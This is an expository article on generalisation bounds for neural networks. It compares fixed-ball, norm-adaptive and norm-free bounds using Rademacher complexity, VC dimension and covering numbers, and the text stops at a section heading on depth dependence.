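# Generalisation bounds for neural networks with bounded and unbounded weights

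## What a generalisation bound says and how the set of allowed weights enters it

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the examples it learned from. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the network fits its examples. A large network can fit even randomly assigned labels, and Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) start from this puzzle in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. A close fit is therefore not evidence that a network will do well on new data. That evidence has to come from some other property of the trained network, and the usual candidate is the size of its weights. Many bounds hold only for networks whose weights stay within a fixed limit, but ordinary training imposes no such limit,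 and under the most common loss for classification the weights can grow for as long as training runs.

### Losses, gaps and classes of functions

Suppose that $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ come independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function $\ell$ scores a prediction against the true label. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; the logistic loss, for a label $y=\pm1$ and a real-valued score $h(x)$, is $\ln(1+e^{-y\,h(x)})$, which falls towards zero as the score grows in the right direction but never gets there. The training loss and the expected loss of a function $h$ are

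$$F_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(x_i),y_i),\qquad F(h)=\mathbb E\,[\ell(h(x),y)],$$

and the generalisation gap is $F(h)-F_S(h)$.

For a function chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is an ordinary sampling error. If losses lie between 0 and 1, it stays below $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A trained function does not qualify, because training picked it for its low loss on this very sample. The standard remedy is to prove something about every function that training might have picked. The set of functions that the proof covers is the hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, and uniform convergence is the statement that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

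$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}|F(h)-F_S(h)|\le\varepsilon .$$

How small $\varepsilon$ can be depends on how rich the class is, and there are several ways to measure richness. Rademacher complexity is the degree to which the best function in the class can match random signs on the training inputs:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i),$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin. A single function has complexity 0. A class that can produce every pattern of $\pm1$ on the sample has complexity 1.

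*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses an imaginary second sample of the same size to relate the gap to Rademacher complexity. The proof replaces the expected loss with the average loss on this second sample. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so the proof can attach a random sign to each difference in loss. The worst gap in the class, averaged over samples, is therefore at most twice the average Rademacher complexity of the losses. Because replacing one of the $n$ examples changes the worst gap only slightly, a concentration inequality then turns this bound on the average into one that holds for nearly every sample.

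Two other measures are the covering number and the VC dimension. The covering number $N(r,\mathcal H)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class $\mathcal H$ is within distance $r$ of at least one of them. The VC dimension, which applies to classifiers, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A halfspace labels a point by the side of a hyperplane it falls on. With $d$ input coordinates, the VC dimension of halfspaces is $d+1$, or $d$ if the hyperplane must pass through the origin.

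The margin of a prediction is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of a wrong one. With two labels and a single output $f(x)$, the margin is conventionally $y f(x)$. The size of a weight vector is its Euclidean length $\|w\|$. The size of a weight matrix $W$ is commonly measured by either its Frobenius norm or its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{jk}W_{jk}^2}$ is the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries written as one long vector. The spectral norm $\|W\|_\sigma=\max_{\|x\|=1}\|Wx\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

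### Linear predictors, worked in full

Take the functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$, on inputs with $\|x_i\|\le R$. The sum over examples moves inside the inner product, and the best $w$ points along the resulting vector at full length $B$:

$$\mathfrak R_S=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\Big\langle w,\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\Big\rangle=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\Big\| .$$

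The mean of a length is at most the square root of the mean squared length. In the squared length every cross term $\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ with $i\neq j$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathfrak R_S\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The input dimension does not appear in the bound. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) use this case as the model for their network bounds in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, with products of layer norms replacing $\|w\|$.

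To get from scores to losses, suppose that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ when the score changes by 1. Passing scores through such a function multiplies the complexity by at most $\rho$, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David obtain, for all $w$ in the ball at once and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$F(w)\le F_S(w)+\frac{2\rho BR}{\sqrt n}+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is the largest value the loss can take. (For the logistic loss $c$ itself grows roughly like $BR$, so a large ball costs twice over.)

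With $R=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the complexity bound $BR/\sqrt n$ is 0.1 at $B=10$ and 10 at $B=1{,}000$. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a gap above 1, so the bound for the larger ball is vacuous. Yet the two balls contain the same classifiers. Multiplying a weight vector of length 10 by 100 does not change the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$ for any $x$, so the predicted labels and the error rate on any data stay the same. Without a limit on $B$, the complexity is infinite if any training input is non-zero, because a longer $w$ can always match the random signs with a larger score.

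Counting labels avoids this. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, quote the classic result that a class of VC dimension $d$ has a gap in error rate of at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. For halfspaces this is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, whatever the length of $w$. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$ it is 0.1 before the constant, the same as the norm bound at $B=10$. With $d=1{,}000{,}000$ it is 10, while the norm bound is still 0.1. Without a limit on the norm, some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable. For halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin, Kontorovich and Larsen construct distributions in which some halfspace fits the whole sample and still has an error of order $d\ln(n/d)/n$.

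Covering numbers show the same trade-off between dimension and norm within a single class. A grid in $d$ dimensions covers the predictions of the norm-$B$ linear class to a root-mean-square distance $r$ with $N$ points, where $\ln N\le d\ln(2BR\sqrt d/r)$. This bound is roughly proportional to the dimension but grows only logarithmically with the norm. In *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari derive a bound of order $B^2R^2/r^2$, which grows with the square of the norm but does not depend on the dimension. Neither bound is better in general.

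Using the margin removes the oddity about rescaling. We replace the zero-one loss with a ramp that equals 1 when the margin is zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at margin $\gamma$, and stays at 0 beyond that. The ramp is never below the zero-one loss and has a slope of magnitude $1/\gamma$, so the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, plus the usual term in $\delta$. Multiplying $w$ by 100 also multiplies the margins by 100, so $B/\gamma$ does not change. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies this ratio as the quantity that matters, and notes that if the norm were ignored, one could reach any margin by scaling up the weights.

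One can equally well fix $\|w\|=1$ and let the margin carry everything. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, do so and settle the rate up to constants. With inputs of norm at most 1 and every training example at margin above $\gamma$, the error rate is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2n)}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}.$$

Set beside the $d\ln(n/d)/n$ of the dimension-based bound, $1/\gamma^2$ has taken the place of $d$. For weights of any other length, $\gamma$ becomes the normalised margin, here the smallest training margin divided by $\|w\|$. (In a network, the divisor is the power of the weight norm with which the output scales.)

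### From one ball to all weights

The fixed-ball theorem requires $B$ to be chosen before the data arrive, but the norm of the trained $w$ is known only after training. Setting $B=\|w\|$ at that point is invalid, because the theorem's failure probability applies to a single ball fixed in advance. This problem arises in *The Nyström method for convex loss functions* (2020), where the predictor is trained with a penalty on its norm and that norm is random.

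The way out is to prove the theorem for many balls at once. Take $B=1,2,4,8$ and so on, number the balls $i=1,2,3,\dots$, and allow the $i$-th a failure probability of $\delta/(2i^2)$. These add up to less than $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of the theorems holds. Any given $w$ then uses the smallest ball that contains it, whose radius is at most $2\|w\|$ (or 1, if $w$ is short). For a loss between 0 and 1 the result, for all $w$ whatsoever, is

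$$F(w)\le F_S(w)+\frac{4\rho R\max(\|w\|,\tfrac12)}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)+4\ln\!\big(2+\log_2\max(\|w\|,1)\big)}{n}} .$$

This bound adapts to the norm of $w$, so there is no need to guess $B$. Rounding up to the next ball increases the main term by at most a factor of 2 (for weights of length at least 1/2), and the union over infinitely many balls contributes only the logarithm of a logarithm. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 0.033 for a single ball fixed in advance, 0.047 for a weight vector of length 1,000 under the union, and 0.049 at length one million. The union does not help with large weights, because the main term still grows in proportion to $\|w\|$. At length 1,000 with $\rho=R=1$, the main term is 40.

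This technique is routine and works for other measures of size. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) applies it to the distance between trained and initial weights, with radii $5\times2^j$. Kakade and colleagues give a margin bound that holds for all $\gamma$ at once, again with an added doubly logarithmic term. Kontorovich and Larsen prove that such a term is necessary for halfspaces through the origin in the plane, but in their case the union is over levels of error rather than norm.

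### Four kinds of statement

Results on generalisation differ in which weights they cover and in what the bound contains.

1. A fixed-ball bound: for every $w$ with $\|w\|\le B$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon(B)$. The class is norm-constrained.
2. A norm-adaptive bound: for every $w$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon(\|w\|)$, which grows with the norm.
3. A norm-free bound: for every $w$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, and no norm appears. The VC bound for halfspaces is one, and parameter-counting bounds extend it to networks.
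4. A bound for a training method: the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for the weights that this method reaches, with no promise about any others.

A norm-free bound covers every training method, whereas a fixed-ball bound covers a method only once the method has been shown to stay in the ball. The ball can also be centred at the initial weights instead of the origin. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) limits the Frobenius distance of the hidden-layer weights from their initial values, because gradient methods often end close to where they began. The paper's theorem about the ball does not depend on this observation about training.

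Nagarajan and Kolter show that restricting a fixed-ball bound to a smaller, better-chosen set does not always give a useful bound for a training method. They define the tightest possible uniform convergence bound, which covers only the functions that the method returns on typical samples, and give a linear classifier with small test error for which even this bound is nearly 1. Their inputs have a few informative coordinates and very many noisy ones, and the learned weights depend on both. Negating the noisy coordinates of the training set gives a sample that is just as likely as the original, but on which the trained classifier gets every label wrong. Any two-sided bound that holds for all returned functions on all typical samples must be at least as large as the gap between the classifier's test error and its error on this negated sample. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the test error is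 small by analysing the returned function directly, which avoids this requirement.

"Unconstrained" can describe either the class of allowed weights or the training run, and neither implies the other. If the class is unconstrained, the theorem covers weights of every size, including those from a method that keeps its weights small. If the training run is unconstrained, the method imposes no cap or penalty, but the weights may still stay fairly small, and then a norm-adaptive bound can be useful. A penalty limits the weights without an explicit cap. If training minimises the average loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, the minimum is at most $\ell_0$, the average loss at $w=0$, so the solution satisfies $\|w\|\le\sqrt{\ell_0/\lambda}$. For the logistic loss, $\ell_0=\ln 2$, so $\lambda=0.0001$ confines the solution to a ball of radius about 83. This radius goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

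If there is no penalty and some $w$ classifies the data perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite $w$, because lengthening that $w$ always lowers the loss. Gradient descent can then make the weights grow without limit. The weights are still finite after any finite number of steps $T$, so a norm-adaptive bound still applies, but if it contains $\|w\|$ alone, it grows without limit as training continues. A bound in $\|w\|/\gamma$ may stay bounded, because the margins may grow as fast as the weights.

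## Bounds with no limit on the weights

Halfspaces have the same VC dimension however long their weight vectors are, and parameter counting gives neural networks a similar guarantee. The standard theory concerns networks built from the ReLU function $[u]_+=\max(u,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network of depth $L$ computes

$$f(x)=W_L\big[W_{L-1}[\cdots[W_1x+b_1]_+\cdots]_++b_{L-1}\big]_++b_L .$$

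The matrices $W_k$ contain the weights, and the vectors $b_k$ contain the biases, which are added constants. Each entry of a layer's output is a unit, and the width $m$ is the size of the largest layer, including the input. Let $P$ be the total number of weights and biases, which is roughly $m^2L$ for a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. In the unconstrained class, all $P$ numbers can take any real value.

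### Counting the labellings

How many points can such a class label in every possible way? Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers satisfies

$$c\,PL\log(P/L)\;\le\;\text{VC dimension}\;\le\;C\,PL\log P$$

for absolute constants $c$ and $C$. The two sides agree up to a constant unless the network has nearly as many layers as parameters. Earlier, Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir (1998), in *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, had found growth of order $P\log P$ at a fixed depth and $P^2$ when the depth is unlimited.

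The upper bound comes from fixing $n$ inputs and treating the parameters as the variables. For example, in the network $f(x)=w_3[w_1x]_++w_4[w_2x]_+$, once the signs of $w_1x$ and $w_2x$ are known, the output is one of four polynomials in the weights: $0$, $w_3w_1x$, $w_4w_2x$ or the sum of the last two. For a larger network, the proof divides the parameter space into regions, one layer at a time. Within a region, each unit is either on or off for each of the $n$ inputs, so the input to every unit in the next layer is a polynomial whose degree rises by one per layer. By a classical lemma of Warren, $q$ polynomials of degree $D$ in $P\le q$ variables have at most $2(2eqD/P)^P$ sign patterns over the whole of $\mathbb R^P$. Multiplying over the layers gives at most $(4enL)^{\bar LP}$ labellings of $n$ points when $n\ge\bar LP$. Here $\bar L$ lies between 1 and $L$, and is largest when most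 of the parameters are near the input. All $2^n$ labellings can occur only if $2^n$ is no larger than this count, which limits $n$ to the order of $PL\log P$. The bound does not depend on the size of the weights, because an unbounded region counts once, like any other.

Bartlett and colleagues prove the lower bound by storing labels in the binary digits of the weights. They take $N$ numbers with $M$ digits each. An input specifies a pair $(j,i)$. The first layer selects the $j$-th number, the later layers extract its digits in blocks, and the output is the $i$-th digit. Choosing the digits freely produces every labelling of the $NM$ possible inputs. Extracting a digit requires a jump from 0 to 1 over a very short interval, which the construction achieves with weights as large as $2^{M+2}$.

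A VC bound on the gap in error rate is of order $\sqrt{PL\log P/n}$. For a network with $P = 1{,}000$ parameters and $L = 3$ layers, trained on $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ examples, this is about 0.17, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out the constant. AlexNet has 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, according to *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017). For AlexNet, $\sqrt{P/n}$ alone is about 7, before including the depth, the logarithm or the constant, so the bound is vacuous.

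Better constants would not make this bound useful if the class can label some $2n$ points in every way. Suppose the inputs are uniform over those points and there are $n$ training examples. Some function in the class then labels every training example correctly and every other point wrongly, so its expected error is at least 1/2. These points are artificial, however, and the class may be less able to fit arbitrary labels on real photographs.

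### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than chance. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same architecture also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

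The experiment is close to a direct measurement of Rademacher complexity, with random labels in place of random signs. The labels had ten values rather than two, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same behaviour with two. They therefore expect a complexity of about 1, which would make any bound based on it useless.

They support the experiment with a theorem: a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs. One can project the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide, place a kink just before each point, and set the slopes from left to right so that the function passes through every label. With $4n+d$ weights the network can fit $2n$ points, so it can be right on one sample of size $n$ and wrong on a second. The gap must then be at least 1/2 on one of the two samples, which rules out a useful two-sided uniform bound for the whole class. (If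 two neighbouring points on the line have opposite labels and lie a distance $g$ apart, the slope between them must be $2/g$, so crowded points require large weights.)

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the objection to the idea that training searches only a small, simple part of the class. If it did, training error on the random labels would have been high, but it was low. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and so acts as a soft norm limit, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR10 labels, although AlexNet did not. Good test results did not depend on weight decay either. When trained without data augmentation, Inception had a test accuracy of 86.03% with weight decay and 85.75% without it.

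The argument rules out a useful bound that depends only on the architecture and the inputs. A norm-adaptive bound can still be useful if networks that fit random labels need larger weights than networks that fit true ones. A bound for a training method can also depend on the labels, although Nagarajan and Kolter's example limits what uniform convergence can do even then.

### Covering numbers when every weight is at most $B$

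The VC dimension ignores weight size altogether, so it cannot tell us how much a limit would help. Covering numbers can. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, consider all networks of width at most $m$ and depth at most $L$ on inputs in $[0,1]^d$, with every weight and bias at most $B\ge1$ in absolute value. Here $B$ limits the single largest entry rather than the length of the whole weight vector. For distances $r<1/2$, and with logarithms to base 2 from here on, they prove

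$$\ln N(r,\mathcal H)\ \text{ is of order }\ m^2L\,\log\frac{(m+1)^LB^L}{r}.$$

The upper bound holds for every width and depth, and the lower bound for $m,L\ge60$.

The upper bound follows from rounding the weights:

1. If two networks have the same shape and no weight differs by more than $\eta$, their outputs differ by at most $L(m+1)^LB^{L-1}\eta$ anywhere on $[0,1]^d$. An error in an early layer can grow by a factor of up to about $(m+1)B$ in each layer it passes through.
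2. Rounding each weight to a multiple of $2^{-b}$ changes it by at most $2^{-b}$. With $b=\lceil\log(L(m+1)^LB^{L-1}/r)\rceil$ the output moves by at most $r$, so the rounded networks form a cover.
3. Each rounded weight has at most $4\cdot2^bB$ possible values, and there are at most about $2m^2L$ weights. The logarithm of the number of rounded networks is therefore at most a constant times $m^2L\log(2^{b+2}B)$.

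This type of cover was already standard. The new part is the lower bound, which shows that no other cover does much better. Ou and Bölcskei use half of the layers to construct a piecewise linear function of one variable with about $m^2L$ breakpoints, and the other half to magnify it. Each magnifying layer can multiply the height by $B\lfloor m/2\rfloor$. Taller functions allow more distinguishable heights at each breakpoint, and so more functions that lie at least $2r$ apart. The upper and lower bounds match only in their scaling. The constants in the two proofs differ by a factor of nearly three billion, and Ou and Bölcskei chose them for convenience.

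Expanding the logarithm separates the effects:

$$m^2L\,\big(L\log(m+1)+L\log B+\log(1/r)\big).$$

The bound depends on the size of the weights only through $\log B$. With $m=100$, $L=10$ and $r=0.01$, the bracket is 73 at $B=1$ and 173 at $B=1{,}000$. A thousandfold increase in the permitted weights therefore multiplies the bound by 2.4, whereas the norm bound for linear predictors, $BR/\sqrt n$, would grow a thousandfold. This weaker dependence on $B$ comes with a factor of $m^2L$, here 100,000, which makes the bound useless for a sample of ordinary size at either value of $B$. The two covers of the linear class involve the same trade-off. The width also appears beside $B$ inside the logarithm, because a wide layer can amplify a signal by adding up many small contributions.

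If only $s$ of the weights are non-zero, the factor $m^2L$ in front of the upper bound becomes $\min(s,m^2L)$, so it scales with the number of non-zero weights.

### Truncating the output

The covering number goes to infinity as $B$ does, because the unconstrained class contains $x\mapsto c\,x_1$ for every number $c$. No finite set of functions has a member within a fixed distance of each of these.

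Many regression problems have targets in a known range, say $[-1,1]$, and there one can replace each output $u$ by $\max(-1,\min(1,u))$ without losing accuracy. The truncated class has a finite covering number again, even though the weights inside the network remain unlimited. Ou and Bölcskei prove that for $m,L\ge2$ and any distribution of the inputs,

$$\log N(r,\mathcal H)\le C\,m^2L^2\log(mL)\log(1/r),$$

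where the distance is root-mean-square over that distribution.

Rounding does not help here, because infinitely many rounded values remain. The proof instead uses the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. At scale $\gamma$, it is the largest number of points $x_i$ with thresholds $y_i$ such that, for every pattern of zeros and ones, some function in the class is at least $y_i+\gamma$ at the ones and at most $y_i$ at the zeros. The pseudodimension drops the gap $\gamma$ and requires only that the function exceed $y_i$ at the ones, so it is at least as large. For networks, the pseudodimension is at most the VC dimension of a slightly larger network. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm*, use the standard trick of making the threshold an extra input and subtracting it from the output, so that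 the label is positive when the original output exceeds the threshold. The same argument covers truncated networks, because truncation is itself a small ReLU network, $[u+1]_+-[u-1]_+-1$, which adds two layers. The VC bound of Bartlett and colleagues then limits the fat-shattering dimension to a constant times $m^2L^2\log(mL)$ at every scale. By a theorem of Mendelson and Vershynin, the covering number of a class of functions between $-1$ and $1$ is at most $(2/r)^{K\,\text{fat}(cr)}$, with absolute constants $K$ and $c$.

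The case of inputs in $[0,1]$ illustrates why truncation works. A truncated network with large weights can jump from $-1$ to $1$ over a very short interval, and increasing the weights further only makes the jump steeper. Two functions with such jumps at nearby positions $s$ and $t$ differ on an interval of length about $|s-t|$. Their root-mean-square distance under uniform inputs is therefore about $2\sqrt{|s-t|}$, and finitely many jump positions are enough for a cover. However, their largest pointwise difference is 2 no matter how close $s$ and $t$ are, so even the truncated class has no finite cover in that distance. The bounded-weight theorem does hold for this stricter distance.

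Ou and Bölcskei give no matching lower bound for the truncated class, so the effect of removing the weight limit could be smaller than their formula gives. Either way, the factor $m^2L$ remains, and the resulting generalisation bound is vacuous for the same networks as the VC bound.

### Weights stored in finitely many bits

A computer cannot store an arbitrary real number, so every network that anyone has trained belongs to a finite class. If each of $P$ weights occupies $k$ bits, a given architecture has at most $2^{kP}$ members. Applying the single-function bound to each of them, and dividing the failure probability equally, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

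$$F(h)-F_S(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{kP\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every network in the class and any loss between 0 and 1. No norm appears, and no depth either. But at $k=32$ a gap of 0.1 requires about 1,100 examples per parameter, or 1.8 billion for the Inception network above. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. With a single bit per weight, the bound for that network would still be 3.4.

How much does the rounding itself shrink the class? For weights that are multiples of $2^{-b}$ strictly between $-2^{a+1}$ and $2^{a+1}$, Ou and Bölcskei find a log covering number of order

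$$m^2L\,\min\Big\{a+b,\ \log\frac{(m+1)^L2^{aL}}{r}\Big\},$$

with the lower bound again restricted to networks that are large enough. At coarse distances the logarithm is the smaller term, and the class looks like one with real weights of size up to about $2^a$. At very fine distances the cover has to list nearly every distinct network, and the count stops growing at about $a+b$ bits per weight.

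### What large weights buy

For one basic class of functions, removing the limit on the weights lets a network of a given size approximate them only slightly better, if at all. The class consists of the 1-Lipschitz functions on $[0,1]$ with values in $[-1,1]$, which change by at most $|x-y|$ between any two points $x$ and $y$. Ou and Bölcskei show that sufficiently large networks with all weights at most 1 approximate every such function with error at most a constant times $1/(m^2L^2\log m)$. With unlimited weights, the worst-case root-mean-square error is still at least a constant times $1/(m^2L^2(\log(mL))^2)$. Unlimited weights can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of order $(\log(mL))^2/\log m$.

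The lower limit follows from the truncated cover. Suppose that networks come within $\kappa$ of every 1-Lipschitz function. The truncated networks then do too, so a cover of them at distance $\kappa$ gives a cover of the Lipschitz functions at distance $4\kappa$. Any such cover has at least $2^{c/\kappa}$ members for some constant $c$, because a 1-Lipschitz function can turn up or down on each of about $1/\kappa$ short intervals. Hence $1/\kappa$ is at most of order $m^2L^2\log(mL)\log(1/\kappa)$, and solving for $\kappa$ gives the stated limit.

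Large weights may help more in other tasks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, imitate a network of width $m$ and depth $L$ by a deep one whose width is only of order $d$. Their construction packs the outputs of a whole layer into the binary digits of one number and extracts them for the next layer. It uses about $m^2L^2$ parameters, up to logarithms. Keeping the weights below a constant multiplies this number by about $mL$, though a better construction with small weights may exist.

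### Regression with and without a weight limit

In nonparametric regression the labels are $y_i=g(x_i)+\text{noise}$, and the aim is to recover an unknown function $g$ about which one assumes little beyond smoothness. The usual estimator is the network in a chosen class with the smallest squared error on the sample. Suppose that the class contains a function within $\kappa$ of $g$ and that all outputs stay in a fixed range. In the form that Ou and Bölcskei give it, the expected squared distance between the estimate and $g$ is at most a constant times

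$$\kappa^2+\frac{\log N(\kappa^2,\mathcal H)+1}{n},$$

where the cover uses the largest pointwise difference. A bigger class lowers $\kappa$ and raises the covering number, so the theory chooses the size of the network to balance the two.

Schmidt-Hieber limits every parameter to absolute value 1. Earlier theory often required weights that tend to infinity with the sample size, which makes steep functions easy to build. He considers such weights unrealistic because common initialisation methods start from nearly orthogonal matrices, whose entries are at most 1, and trained weights are typically not far from their initial values. His networks may have many more potential parameters than examples, but only $s$ of them can be non-zero. This $s$ acts as the effective dimension of the model and has to be chosen to suit $n$. The estimator then reaches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors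 for functions composed of simpler ones, and the rate depends on the number of variables in each component rather than on $d$.

Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, obtain similar rates with neither restriction. Their networks are fully connected, the weights can be of any size, and depth or width grows with the sample size. No pointwise cover is available for this class, so they use truncation and the VC dimension. For 1-Lipschitz functions of one variable, their bound is of order $(\log n)^6n^{-2/3}$, while the best possible rate is $n^{-2/3}$. The extra factor still matters at $n=1{,}000{,}000$, where $(\ln n)^6$ is about seven million and $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

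Ou and Bölcskei remove the factor by limiting the weights to 1. They keep the width fixed and let the depth $L$ grow like $n^{1/6}$. The approximation error is then of order $L^{-2}=n^{-1/3}$, and the log covering number is of order $L^2=n^{1/3}$, so both terms of the bound are of order $n^{-2/3}$. Small weights therefore suffice for the optimal rate. Unlimited weights may not make the estimator worse, though, since the six logarithms are in an upper bound and may come from the method of proof.

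All these rates require the number of active parameters to be small compared with the number of examples. In the one-dimensional case, that number grows only like $n^{1/6}$, so a sample a million times larger requires a network ten times deeper. Parameter counting gives no rate for networks with far more active weights than examples, and the existing regression results for such networks use a limit on a norm instead.

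## Bounds that limit the size of the weights

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proved that a limit on the size of the weights can replace a limit on their number. The networks consist of sigmoid units, which pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a fixed, bounded, S-shaped function. The absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to at most $B$.

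The 1996 conference version, *For valid generalization*, shows that if a two-layer network obeys the limit at its output unit, the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$ is at most of order $B^2d/\gamma^2$, up to logarithms. With $B=10$, $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.5$, $B^2d/\gamma^2$ is 40,000, regardless of the number of hidden units. The error rate on new data is then at most the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{D/n}$ up to logarithms, where $D$ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma/16$.

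The width drops out because a narrow network can imitate a wide one. Write the network as $\sum_j a_jg_j(x)$, with $\sum_j|a_j|\le B$ and hidden units $g_j$ between $-1$ and $1$. Draw $k$ hidden units at random, unit $j$ with probability proportional to $|a_j|$, give each the sign of its $a_j$, average them and multiply by $\sum_j|a_j|$. The expected value of this average is the output of the original network, and its mean squared error is at most $B^2/k$. Some choice of $B^2/r^2$ units therefore comes within root-mean-square distance $r$ of the network, so a cover of the narrow networks also covers the wide ones. (Bartlett takes this sampling lemma from Maurey.)

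For a network with $L$ layers, where every unit is within the limit and every input coordinate is at most $R_\infty$ in absolute value, the dimension is of order $R_\infty^2(CB)^{L(L+1)}\ln d/\gamma^{2L}$ for some constant $C$. This expression still does not depend on the width, but the factor $B^{L(L+1)}$ alone is about a billion when $L=5$ and $B=2$.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks by removing layers one by one until only a linear predictor remained. Consider networks of depth $L$ with one output and no biases, in which $\|W_k\|_F\le B_k$ for each layer and every input has length at most $R$. Let $f(x)$ stand for whatever enters layer $L-1$. One round of the argument goes as follows:

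1. The output is the inner product of $W_L$ with the last hidden layer. As with linear predictors, the best $W_L$ points along the signed sum of the hidden vectors, so $n\,\mathfrak R_S$ is at most $B_L$ times the expected largest length of $\sum_i\sigma_i[W_{L-1}f(x_i)]_+$.
2. Let $w_j$ be the rows of $W_{L-1}$. Since $[cu]_+=c[u]_+$ for $c\ge0$, the squared length equals $\sum_j\|w_j\|^2\big(\sum_i\sigma_i[\langle w_j/\|w_j\|,f(x_i)\rangle]_+\big)^2$. The Frobenius limit is a budget for $\sum_j\|w_j\|^2$, and the largest value comes from spending all of it on the single best direction. One unit then does as well as any number of them.
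3. A contraction inequality removes the ReLU from this unit at the cost of a factor of 2.
4. What remains is $B_{L-1}$ times the length of $\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)$, which has the same form as before with one layer fewer.

After the last hidden layer only $\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$ is left, whose mean is at most $R\sqrt n$. Hence

$$\mathfrak R_S\le 2^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^LB_k\Big)\frac{R}{\sqrt n}.$$

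The limits $B_k$ must be fixed before the data are seen, but a union bound over balls of different radii, as for linear predictors, gives a bound that adapts to the norms of the learned weights. Biases can be included by giving each layer a constant extra input.

Neyshabur and colleagues prove this for a family of norms, which take the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights entering each unit and then the $\ell_q$ norm of the results over the units of a layer. The Frobenius norm is the case $p=q=2$. The bound does not depend on the width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$. Otherwise it contains the width to the power $(L-1)(1-1/p-1/q)$, and for three or more layers some dependence on the width is unavoidable. The case $p=2$, $q=\infty$ limits only the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. If we replace a unit by $m$ identical copies and a unit in the next layer averages them with weights $1/m$, the function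 stays the same, but the averaging unit's weight vector has length only $1/\sqrt m$. With enough copies, networks can realise any labelling of any number of points with an arbitrarily small product of norms, so limiting this product gives no generalisation guarantee.

### A milder dependence on depth

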